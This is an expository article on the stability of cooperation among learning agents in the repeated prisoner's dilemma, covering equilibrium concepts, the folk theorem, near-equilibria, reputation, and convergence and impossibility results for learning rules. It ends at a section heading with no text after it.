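# Stability of Cooperation among Learning Agents

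## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the meanings of "stable"

Learning agents cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to their own payoffs and come to act for one another's benefit, though each gives something up to do so. The agents may be animals under natural selection, people in a laboratory, or computer programs that set prices or negotiate. Most of the economists, biologists and computer scientists who study this cooperation start from a small model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but in any single round each does better by defecting.

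Two programs, A and B, might adjust their rules of play over thousands of rounds of this game until they cooperate every time. Calling their cooperation stable could mean that neither program would earn more under a different rule, which is a claim about incentives. It could also mean that cooperation would last even if A defected by mistake, a newcomer replaced B, or both programs kept learning for another million rounds, which is a claim about dynamics. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

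### The game and six ways to play it

In each round the players move at the same time, and each receives a payoff that depends on both moves. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of the lone cooperator (0). The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma, because A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). Most authors also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

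If the players meet only once, defection is the obvious choice. Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the consequences of defecting, and people respond to that. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes an experiment by Danieli in which people played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 15% for those who were randomly re-paired within a group of four after every round.

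The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. It is either the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one or the probability that another round follows, and the algebra is the same for both. With δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average. To keep long and short games comparable, it helps to express the value of a whole game as a payoff per round:

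V = (1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …),

where π₀ is the payoff in the first round, π₁ in the next, and so on. Unbroken mutual cooperation is then worth 3 whatever δ is.

A strategy is a complete rule for playing the repeated game. Many of the best known are memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. Five probabilities are enough to describe such a strategy, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). In the table below, "CD" means that the player cooperated and the partner defected. Every strategy in the table except ALLD opens with cooperation.

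| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | copy the partner's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | as TFT, but sometimes forgive a defection | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
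| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | repeat a move that earned 5 or 3, change one that earned 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The one-third in GTFT comes from a calculation by Molander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives his formula as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here are 1/3 and 1/2. (The running text of the entry gives 25%, but the formula yields a third.) Each term is the highest probability of forgiveness at which one way of exploiting the partner does no better than mutual cooperation. Suppose the partner forgives with probability q and the game is long. A player who always defects averages 5q + (1 − q), which exceeds 3 when q exceeds 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3q)/2, which exceeds 3 when q exceeds 1/3.

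### What one mistake does

Two TFT players cooperate forever if nobody errs, and so do two WSLS players. The pairs' behavior can differ only after a mistake, such as player A defecting once by accident.

| Round | Two TFT players (A, B) | Payoffs | Two WSLS players (A, B) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A slips) | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | C, D | 0, 5 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
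| 4 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |

Under TFT, B responds to A's mistaken defection by defecting in round 2, while A copies B's earlier move and cooperates. In round 3, A defects and B cooperates. They continue to take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. If mistakes keep happening at any fixed rate below one half, however small, each player's long-run average falls to (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

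Under WSLS, A has just earned 5 and so repeats the defection, while B has just earned 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, which counts as a loss, so both switch back to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. Two GTFT players also recover, unlike two grim-trigger players, who never do, but their recovery is less predictable. Each round brings a one-in-three chance of forgiveness, so on average two retaliatory defections follow the slip.

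The same rule that lets WSLS recover quickly also lets defectors exploit it. Against ALLD, a WSLS player cooperates every other round and earns 0, 1, 0, 1, while the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1. Rapoport and Chammah, who identified the rule early in the field's history, named it "simpleton". Its reputation improved after Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

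### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

Write V(i, j) for the per-round value that a player using strategy i gets against a partner using strategy j. Two players who both use i are in a Nash equilibrium if neither can gain by switching alone:

V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every strategy j.

The deviation gain is the most a player could gain by switching strategies, that is, the largest value of V(j, i) − V(i, i) over all j. It cannot be negative, because j = i gives zero, and it equals zero exactly when the pair is in a Nash equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium, or near-equilibrium, is a pair whose deviation gain is at most some small number ε. (When the two players use different strategies, each has a deviation gain and the larger one counts.) The definition does not specify how small ε must be, so "near" means little unless the value of ε is given. On the per-round scale, a gain of 0.1 is about a thirtieth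 of the payoff from mutual cooperation, and a gain of 2 is two-thirds of it.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work through grim trigger with the same payoffs. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 per round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 ever after, worth 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Below that threshold, a defector gains 2 − 4δ per round, which is 0.4 at δ = 0.4. The threshold rises with the temptation payoff T. If T increases to 10 and the other payoffs are unchanged, the threshold becomes 7/9.

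Against TFT, steady defection has the same consequence, 5 once and 1 thereafter, so resisting ALLD again takes δ ≥ 1/2. But a TFT player, unlike a grim-trigger player, takes a defector back, and that opens a cleverer deviation: defect, cooperate to make peace, defect again. The alternating player earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 + δ) per round. Steady cooperation matches this when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

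Between the two thresholds, TFT is therefore safe from ALLD but is not a Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.6, the alternator gets 3.125 against TFT, which is 0.125 more than the 3 that a player who follows TFT gets. An experimenter who tested TFT only against unconditional defectors would miss this profitable deviation.

Nash equilibrium concerns only the course that play actually takes. A strategy also says what to do after histories that never arise between two error-free players, and its instructions there may be foolish. Subgame perfection is the stricter condition that the strategies be best replies to each other after every history h:

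V(i, i | h) ≥ V(j, i | h) for every h and every j,

where V(i, i | h) is the value of the rest of the game once h has happened. TFT does not meet it, as *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) also shows with the alternating sequence above. Put yourself in B's place after A's slip. If B retaliates as TFT prescribes, B gets 5, 0, 5, 0, worth 5/(1 + δ). If B lets the slip pass, both return to cooperation and B gets 3. So B does better to forgive whenever δ is above 2/3, while TFT is a Nash equilibrium only when δ is at least 2/3. The patience that makes TFT safe in normal play makes its retaliation a bad bargain.

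*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) tests all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies against a condition close to subgame perfection, which requires the prescribed move to be the best one after each of the four possible previous rounds. Only three strategies meet this condition over a range of δ. ALLD always meets it, grim trigger meets it when δ > (T − R)/(T − P), and WSLS meets it when both δ > (T − R)/(R − P) and 2R > T + P. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) gives the same payoff condition for WSLS.

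At the standard payoffs, 2R and T + P both equal 6, so the threshold for δ is 2/2 = 1 and WSLS is not an exact equilibrium for any discount factor below 1. A defector facing WSLS earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, a discounted average of (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) per round, which is slightly more than the 3 from cooperating. The gain from deviating is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99. WSLS is therefore a near-equilibrium here, and the gain approaches zero as δ approaches 1. Raising R alone from 3 to 4 makes WSLS an exact, subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ above 1/3.

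The same arithmetic at δ = 0.9 gives the following figures for two players who share a strategy.

| Strategy | What follows one slip | Deviation gain in normal play | Largest deviation gain after any history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | cooperation resumes at once | 2 | 2 |
| ALLD | mutual defection continues | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | mutual defection forever | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | endless alternation | 0 | 1.70 |
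| GTFT | cooperation resumes after two retaliations on average | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| WSLS | cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection | 0.11 | 0.11 |

TFT's 1.70 arises after both players have defected. Two strict TFT players would then defect forever and earn 1 per round, but either could restore cooperation by cooperating once, and would earn 2.7 instead. Grim trigger and TFT are the only cooperative strategies in the table that are exact equilibria in normal play, and also the only ones that cannot restore cooperation after a mistake. GTFT and WSLS can restore it, but a player can gain slightly by deviating from either.

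Biologists needed a condition suited to populations, in which newcomers arrive in small numbers and mostly meet the incumbents. John Maynard Smith's answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy. Strategy i is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy j,

either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j).

A strategy is evolutionarily stable against a newcomer if the newcomer does worse against incumbents than they do against one another, or if it does equally well against them but does worse against its own kind than they do against it. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium because of how it treats ties, which are common in repeated games. For example, ALLC and TFT players cooperate in every round, both with each other and with their own kind, so all four payoffs are 3. TFT is therefore not evolutionarily stable against ALLC, although at δ = 0.9 no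 player in a TFT population would gain by switching to another strategy. Occasional errors break many such ties, and *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that WSLS is then evolutionarily stable, provided that errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost.

### Three ways in which agents change

Every condition so far compares payoffs while holding everything else fixed. None describes how agents change strategies, which they can do in quite different ways.

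Under selection, individuals need not learn anything. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, through reproduction or imitation. In the standard rule, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the next generation equals its present share times its payoff divided by the population average. If a population starts as half TFT and half ALLD at δ = 0.9, the TFT players average 1.95 (3 among themselves, 0.9 against defectors) and the defectors 1.2. The overall average is 1.575, so TFT's share rises from 50% to about 62% in one generation. If TFT had started below 6% of the population, its share would have fallen. Models of finite populations add chance and mutation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes one in which each step picks one individual to reproduce, with better odds for higher payoffs. The offspring usually keeps the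 parent's strategy but occasionally mutates to a random one, and it replaces a randomly chosen member of the population.

In gradient ascent, each agent's strategy is a set of probabilities. The agent works out which small change in them would raise its payoff fastest and moves in that direction, with its learning rate setting the size of the step. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, place this between perfect rationality and blind imitation, because such agents compute their own improvement but consider only small changes to their current strategy. In their version of the game, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. If the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by r after the player cooperates than after the player defects, each extra unit of cooperation loses the player c and returns br.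 The learner therefore becomes more cooperative when r exceeds c/b and less cooperative when r is below it. Gradient ascent comes to rest where no small change improves an agent's payoff. This is generally a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, which requires that no large change improve it either.

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error, keeping an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. If the situation is what both players did last round, there are four situations and two actions, so the agent keeps eight estimates. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and after each round it adjusts the relevant estimate towards what it just experienced. (The exact update rule comes with the experiments on Q-learners.) Unlike a gradient learner, a Q-learner needs no formula for its payoff. But it learns only about situations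 it visits, so two agents that have cooperated for a long time may have poor estimates of the value of each action after a defection, and may not notice that a different action there would give a higher payoff.

All three kinds of agent must adapt to partners that are also changing. Erev and Roth observe that, for people, what there is to learn in a game depends partly on what the others are learning.

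### Incentive and dynamics

Assessing the stability of incentives requires measuring the deviation gain, both in normal play and after histories that normal play never reaches. Assessing the stability of the dynamics requires measuring whether the population returns to cooperation after a small disturbance and what fraction of a long run it spends cooperating. A population that repeatedly loses cooperation can still cooperate most of the time if it always recovers quickly.

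An exact equilibrium can still be unstable under evolutionary dynamics. In a population of TFT players at δ = 0.9, the deviation gain in normal play is zero. An ALLC mutant earns the same as everyone else, so selection neither removes nor favours it, and its descendants can become common by chance. Once they make up more than four-ninths of the population, a lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it, and ALLD spreads. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, list the drift to ALLC as one of TFT's two weaknesses, along with its inability to correct mistakes. Players who choose best replies can move from TFT to ALLC to ALLD without any chance drift. According to *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), among the sixteen deterministic memory-one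 rules, the best reply to TFT is ALLC, and the best reply to ALLC is ALLD.

A pair of programs can also stay where it is when it is nowhere near equilibrium. Two ALLC programs whose designers have switched learning off will cooperate indefinitely, although either could gain 2 per round by defecting. The same happens by degrees in programs that learn more and more slowly, or that have stopped experimenting. Wolfe and Plotkin found a related effect in mixed populations, where slow learners kept a strong tendency to return cooperation long enough to change where the whole population ended up. So cooperation that lasts to the final round of an experiment is weak evidence about incentives unless someone has checked that the agents could still change and had tried defecting.

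Game theory has no single standard name for cooperation that meets both conditions, so we call cooperation "fully stable" here if no player can gain by deviating after any history and the learning or evolving population returns to it after a small disturbance. The standard is demanding. Grim trigger meets the incentive condition when δ is at least 1/2, but a single accident permanently ends cooperation between two players who use it. WSLS narrowly fails the incentive condition at the standard payoffs, but it resumes cooperation after such an accident.

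Whether a strategy counts as stable also depends on which strategies the analyst includes. If TFT and ALLD are the only options and δ = 0.9, TFT is evolutionarily stable, since it earns 3 against itself while ALLD earns only 1.4 against it. TFT is no longer evolutionarily stable if the analyst adds ALLC, which never defects. García and Traulsen warn that in models with a hand-picked list of strategies, cooperation may evolve but break down as soon as mutation produces a strategy outside the list. They found that models limited to ALLC, TFT and ALLD show more cooperation than models with the full set of strategies that respond to the partner's last move.

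## What game theory proves about exact and approximate cooperation

Grim trigger keeps patient players cooperating because a player who defects gains in one round but loses in every later one. The folk theorem extends this reasoning to repeated games in general, showing that cooperation can be an exact equilibrium among patient players. It does not show that players will reach that equilibrium.

### The folk theorem

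Each player in a repeated game has a minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. At the standard payoffs it is 1, since a player can get at least 1 by always defecting and can get no more if their partner always defects. According to the folk theorem, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that δ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for discounting players in which the equilibrium is also subgame perfect. This version covers all two-player games, and games with more players if the payoffs make it possible to reward those who carry out punishments.

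The proof constructs strategies from a chosen set of payoffs and a pattern of moves that produces them. All players follow the pattern until someone deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the minimax payoff permanently. The deviator gains for one round and loses in every later round, so a patient player keeps to the pattern. However, punishing may also hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategies address this by punishing for a fixed number of rounds and restarting the count if either player fails to carry out the punishment. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need these rules because its punishment is mutual defection, and a player whose partner will always defect can do no better than defect too.

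The same construction supports outcomes that few people would call cooperative. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, A defects and B cooperates in even rounds, and any deviation from this pattern makes both defect forever. If they are patient, A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B is most tempted to deviate in odd rounds, but does better by cooperating if δ is above about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, this arrangement is therefore an exact, subgame-perfect equilibrium, as are grim trigger and defecting in every round.

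*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes the set of equilibrium outcomes among patient players as essentially unrestricted. Cooperation with a deviation gain of zero therefore exists, but this result gives no reason to expect learning agents to reach it rather than mutual defection or an outcome like A's exploitation of B. It also doesn't address whether a cooperating population will keep cooperating when newcomers arrive.

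Cooperation also requires players to stay patient enough over time. Benoît and Krishna give an example with R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, in which δ starts near 1 and falls gradually towards 1/2. If T is 5, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 3/5, so cooperation must fail at some late date. Players anticipate this and defect in every earlier round too, so the only equilibrium payoff is the mutual defection payoff. If T is 4, the threshold is 1/2, δ never drops below it, and the folk theorem holds as long as δ falls slowly enough.

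### When the players know which round is the last

Cooperation disappears in the same way when the number of rounds, N, is fixed and known. Both players defect in round N because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in round N − 1 can change what happens in round N, so they defect in round N − 1 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Every Nash equilibrium of the finite game produces defection in every round, not just those that are subgame perfect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* extends this result to correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate using a random signal.

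In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) note that people in experiments, unlike players who reason by backward induction, cooperate a good deal and tend to stop towards the end. They also note that backward induction leads a player to expect defection in round 1, so it offers no clear guidance if the partner cooperates instead. The partner has then shown that the reasoning does not describe them.

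Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, modeled firms that choose how much to produce over a known number of periods and are satisfied with coming close to their best responses. If the number of periods is large compared with the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel lasts for any given duration. When there are many firms relative to periods, every such equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

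Suppose two players use grim trigger in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for N rounds, without discounting. If both follow it, each earns 3 points per round. A player who defects with m rounds still to come gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each of those m rounds, for a net gain of 2 − 2m. The best deviation is therefore to defect in the last round, which gains 2 points, or an average of 2/N per round. That average is 0.2 in a ten-round game and at most 0.01 once N reaches 200. Grim trigger is then a 0.01-equilibrium in which the players cooperate in every round, even though no exact equilibrium of the game contains any cooperation.

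This depends on fixing ε first and then choosing a long enough game. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) proves that if the length is fixed first, a small enough ε leaves only the exact subgame-perfect equilibria among strategies that do not randomise. So for a finite game, a value of ε means little without the number of rounds.

### Whether a small gain matters

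A player has no obvious reason to forgo the 2 points gained by defecting in round 200. A partner who expects this does best to defect in round 199, which again gains 2 points, and so on. Lindgren and Verendel describe this process using strategies that cooperate conditionally up to round k and defect from then on. Whatever k is, it is better to stop cooperating one round earlier. Each such change gains the player who makes it first an average of 0.01 points per round, but 200 of them reduce both players' payoffs from 3 points per round to 1. Lindgren and Verendel proved that defection from the first round is a stable resting point in a population containing only these strategies, if mutations are rare enough.

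Mailath and colleagues trace the problem to when the gain is measured. Radner's main definition measures it from the start of the game, where a profit in the distant last round looks tiny. In their example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and δ = 0.99, the 1 point a player could gain by defecting in round 500 is worth less than 0.01 at the start of the game but 1 in round 500 itself. If the gain must be small when the player makes the choice, constant defection is the only equilibrium left for any ε below 1.

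Radner also considered an intermediate measure, the average over the remaining rounds. At the standard payoffs and ε = 0.01, two players can then keep cooperating as long as at least 200 rounds are left. In a 1,000-round game, they would cooperate for 801 rounds and then defect for 199. Benoît and Krishna criticize both averages and totals, because a small average can add up to a large total in a long game, and a total that is small relative to the whole game may be large relative to what is left of it. They prove a folk theorem for strategies that pass both tests. Relaxing the standard of equilibrium therefore allows the full range of folk-theorem outcomes again, including exploitation, and does not single out cooperation.

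One defence of near-equilibrium is that working out a better strategy for the 200-round game may take more effort than the 2 points it gains are worth. This is reasonable for complicated games but weak here, because "defect in the last round" is about the easiest improvement to find. The defence is stronger for agents that learn from experience. An agent that sees only its total score after each 200-round game has to detect a difference between 600 and 602, perhaps through a good deal of noise. But an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each round compares 3 with 5, and should find the deviation quickly.

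The analyst may also have the payoffs slightly wrong. Mailath and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium of the true game is always an ε-equilibrium of a model with nearly the same payoffs, so an analyst who discards near-equilibria may discard what the players are doing. With the stricter timing, however, a slight payoff error does not explain cooperation in the last round, because a player would have to value cooperating there 2 points more than the payoff in the table. That is not a small error on a scale from 0 to 5.

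### Doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the players as exact optimisers but changed what they know. In their model, B thinks there is a small probability q that A is a machine that can only play tit-for-tat, although A is in fact an ordinary optimiser.

The argument depends on A's reputation for playing tit-for-tat. If A ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, B learns that A is not committed to it, backward induction applies, and both defect until the end. As long as A copies tit-for-tat, B has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, B can cooperate until A defects and defect from then on. That strategy earns B the full value of cooperation with probability q, and otherwise B loses at most one sucker's payoff. When n is large, the expected gain from q times n rounds of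 cooperation outweighs that loss. By copying tit-for-tat, A gets a total payoff within a single round's payoff difference of B's. A therefore keeps copying, because a long stretch of near-cooperation is worth more than one profitable defection followed by mutual defection until the end.

At the standard payoffs, their bound implies that A plays exactly as tit-for-tat would whenever more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if q is 10% and 602 if q is 1%. The number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on q but not on N. Leaving aside equilibria that the players could improve on together, nobody defects until the last 63 rounds when q is 10%, so a 1,000-round game opens with at least 937 rounds of cooperation. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

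Unlike Radner's, this cooperation is an exact equilibrium, but of a game that includes the doubt. The result is also stronger than the folk theorem's, because long cooperation occurs in every sequential equilibrium, not just in some. (Sequential equilibrium adds to subgame perfection a requirement that beliefs fit the strategies.) Cooperation can last even if B knows that A is an ordinary optimiser, as long as A is unsure whether B knows it. A then keeps pretending otherwise, and B gains by playing along. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very slight lack of common knowledge about N, the length of the game, also makes cooperation possible again.

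The doubt has to be of the right kind, though. If each player merely suspects that the other might enjoy cooperating, Kreps and colleagues find some equilibria with long cooperation and others without it. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that an arbitrarily small suspicion can support any of the folk theorem's outcomes, depending on which odd behaviour the players suspect. Benoît and Krishna show that a single suspicion can support all of them. Whether reputation favours cooperation in practice is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is encouraging. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of what people did.

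### What learners are guaranteed to reach

None of these results describes how players find an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the most favourable answer to that question. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the partner's strategy for the whole repeated game. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as it observes moves, and always plays a best response to them. The beliefs must also not rule out the truth. In its simplest form, this condition requires each player to give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the partner is actually using. The players then come to predict each other's moves accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

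The equilibrium the players approach depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each player believes that the partner uses either grim trigger or ALLD. If both assign 10% probability to grim trigger, then grim trigger is the best response, with an expected payoff of 1.11 per round against 1.04 for always defecting. Both cooperate in round 1, conclude that the partner is playing grim trigger, and cooperate from then on. If both assign only 5% to grim trigger, always defecting is slightly better, so each defects, sees the other defect, and keeps defecting. Both pairs satisfy the theorem's grain-of-truth condition, and both reach an exact equilibrium.

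The condition is demanding because the repeated game has infinitely many strategies and B's strategy depends on B's beliefs about A. A's beliefs must therefore allow for a strategy that is partly a response to A. The learners also learn to predict only the moves that occur. Two Bayesian learners who always cooperate may remain wrong about how the other would react to a defection, so the theorem does not guarantee subgame perfection.

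In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player may respond to its own payoff function and to everyone's current strategies, but not to the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the familiar rules are uncoupled, including replicator dynamics and best-response learning. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that when strategies change smoothly and without chance, and the changes depend only on the current state, no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with only one equilibrium.

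One of their proofs uses a game of James Jordan's in which three players sit in a circle and each wants to choose differently from the next. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses between two actions with even odds. If player 1 moves to 51% while the others stay at 50%, a slight change to player 3's payoffs alone would make that the equilibrium. A rule that finds equilibria must therefore leave player 1 at 51% in the changed game. But player 1's rule cannot take account of player 3's payoffs, so it must leave player 1 at 51% in the original game too. The same goes for players 2 and 3. Since no player corrects its own error, some small disturbance must grow and move the three away from the equilibrium.

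The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every game. Uncoupled rules do converge in several classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is in the second class, so convergence is guaranteed there, but to mutual defection. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium of the one-shot game whenever it has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that in games with many players and comparatively few actions, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. Other uncoupled rules, which Hart and Mas-Colell credit to Foster and Young, spend most of their time near equilibrium but repeatedly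 leave it, so a population using one would look stable in most snapshots.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules and let players use everyone's payoffs. The theorem assumes only that the rule is continuous and deterministic, that it never moves away from a Nash equilibrium, and that convergence means steady progress on a single measure that takes the same value across any connected set of equilibria. Yet in one game with three actions per player, no such rule converges from every starting point. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, so a rule that always converged would have to carry the whole space of strategies smoothly into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole and the space of strategies does not.

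Allowing approximate equilibria does not remove the problem entirely. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a family of games close to this one, no rule of this type can converge to the set of ε-equilibria and also stand still at every one of them. The result holds for ε up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

The looped game is degenerate, meaning that its strategies have more best replies than a typical game would allow. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress that the theorem relies heavily on this degeneracy. In non-degenerate games, one convergent rule is to choose an equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the players must first compute that equilibrium, and no known method can do so efficiently in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every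 convergent rule faces a similar computational barrier, and the conjecture remains open.

Degeneracy is an important concern because repeated games are full of ties like the one between TFT and ALLC. These ties mean that the positive result for non-degenerate games does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though they do not prove that learning fails there. The impossibility theorem does not apply to learners that use randomness, which include most of the algorithms used in practice.

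### Learning without regret

Regret-minimising algorithms come with a different type of guarantee. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round against the moves the others actually made. These algorithms push the average regret towards zero whatever the others do. Milionis and colleagues recount that when all players use them, the average of play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The guarantee covers only this average, so play from round to round may still cycle forever or even be chaotic.

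In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee works against cooperation. If the partner's move is held fixed, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting when the partner cooperates and 1 point less when the partner defects. An agent whose average regret is below 0.01 therefore cooperated in at most 1% of rounds. Two TFT players who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round, although at δ = 0.9 neither could gain by switching strategy. Regret does not account for the retaliation that a defection would have provoked, and the folk theorem relies on that retaliation to sustain cooperation. Agents avoid this problem if they choose among whole strategies for the repeated game, such as TFT and ALLD, and calculate regret over those strategies.

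### When the learning algorithm is the strategy

The equilibria discussed so far consist of the strategies that agents end up playing, but the people who deploy learning agents can also choose their algorithms strategically. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) separates the base game, in which agents act, from a learning game, in which each designer submits an algorithm and receives its long-run average reward. A learning equilibrium, a term from Brafman and Tennenholtz, is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, meaning that no designer could do better by submitting a different algorithm.

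This is a stronger requirement than equilibrium between the learned strategies. Suppose an algorithm learns the best reply to any fixed strategy it meets, and two copies of it learn to play TFT against each other, which is an exact equilibrium at δ = 0.9. Designer A could then submit a fixed program instead, one that cooperates only in odd rounds and answers any defection with ten rounds of defection. B's algorithm would learn that cooperating in every round earns it 1.5 per round, while the most profitable way of defecting earns less than 1.4. It would therefore keep cooperating, and A would earn 4 per round instead of 3. A would gain a point per round by switching algorithms, even though neither player could gain by deviating from the learned TFT strategies. Clifton and Riché make this criticism of work that shows only that an algorithm converges when it plays against itself.

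Their remedy applies the folk theorem to learning algorithms. Each algorithm learns, in blocks of time, the joint behaviour that maximises an agreed measure of welfare, such as the sum of both players' rewards. If the other agent departs from the cooperative algorithm during one block, the algorithm spends the next block learning and applying a punishment, and it returns to cooperation once the other agent does. Clifton and Riché prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium, but only under strong assumptions. Each agent must be able to verify whether the other is following the agreed algorithm, the estimates must improve fast enough, the environment must settle into the same long-run pattern from any starting point, and the punishment must leave a deviator worse off than cooperation does. The payoffs are also long-run averages, so any gain that lasts for a limited time counts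 as exactly zero, including the 2 points from a single unpunished defection, which Radner would have counted as 2/N.

Agents usually cannot inspect each other's learning rules, so Clifton and Riché also built a version that infers defection statistically from the other agent's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy rewards, two copies of it learned to cooperate. Against a naive learner, which pursues only its own reward, the algorithm detected the defection and both agents ended up defecting. The experiment tried only this one deviation. A designer looking for an advantage could try many others, including algorithms that defect rarely enough to avoid detection.

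## Proofs about whether a cooperative strategy can resist every invader

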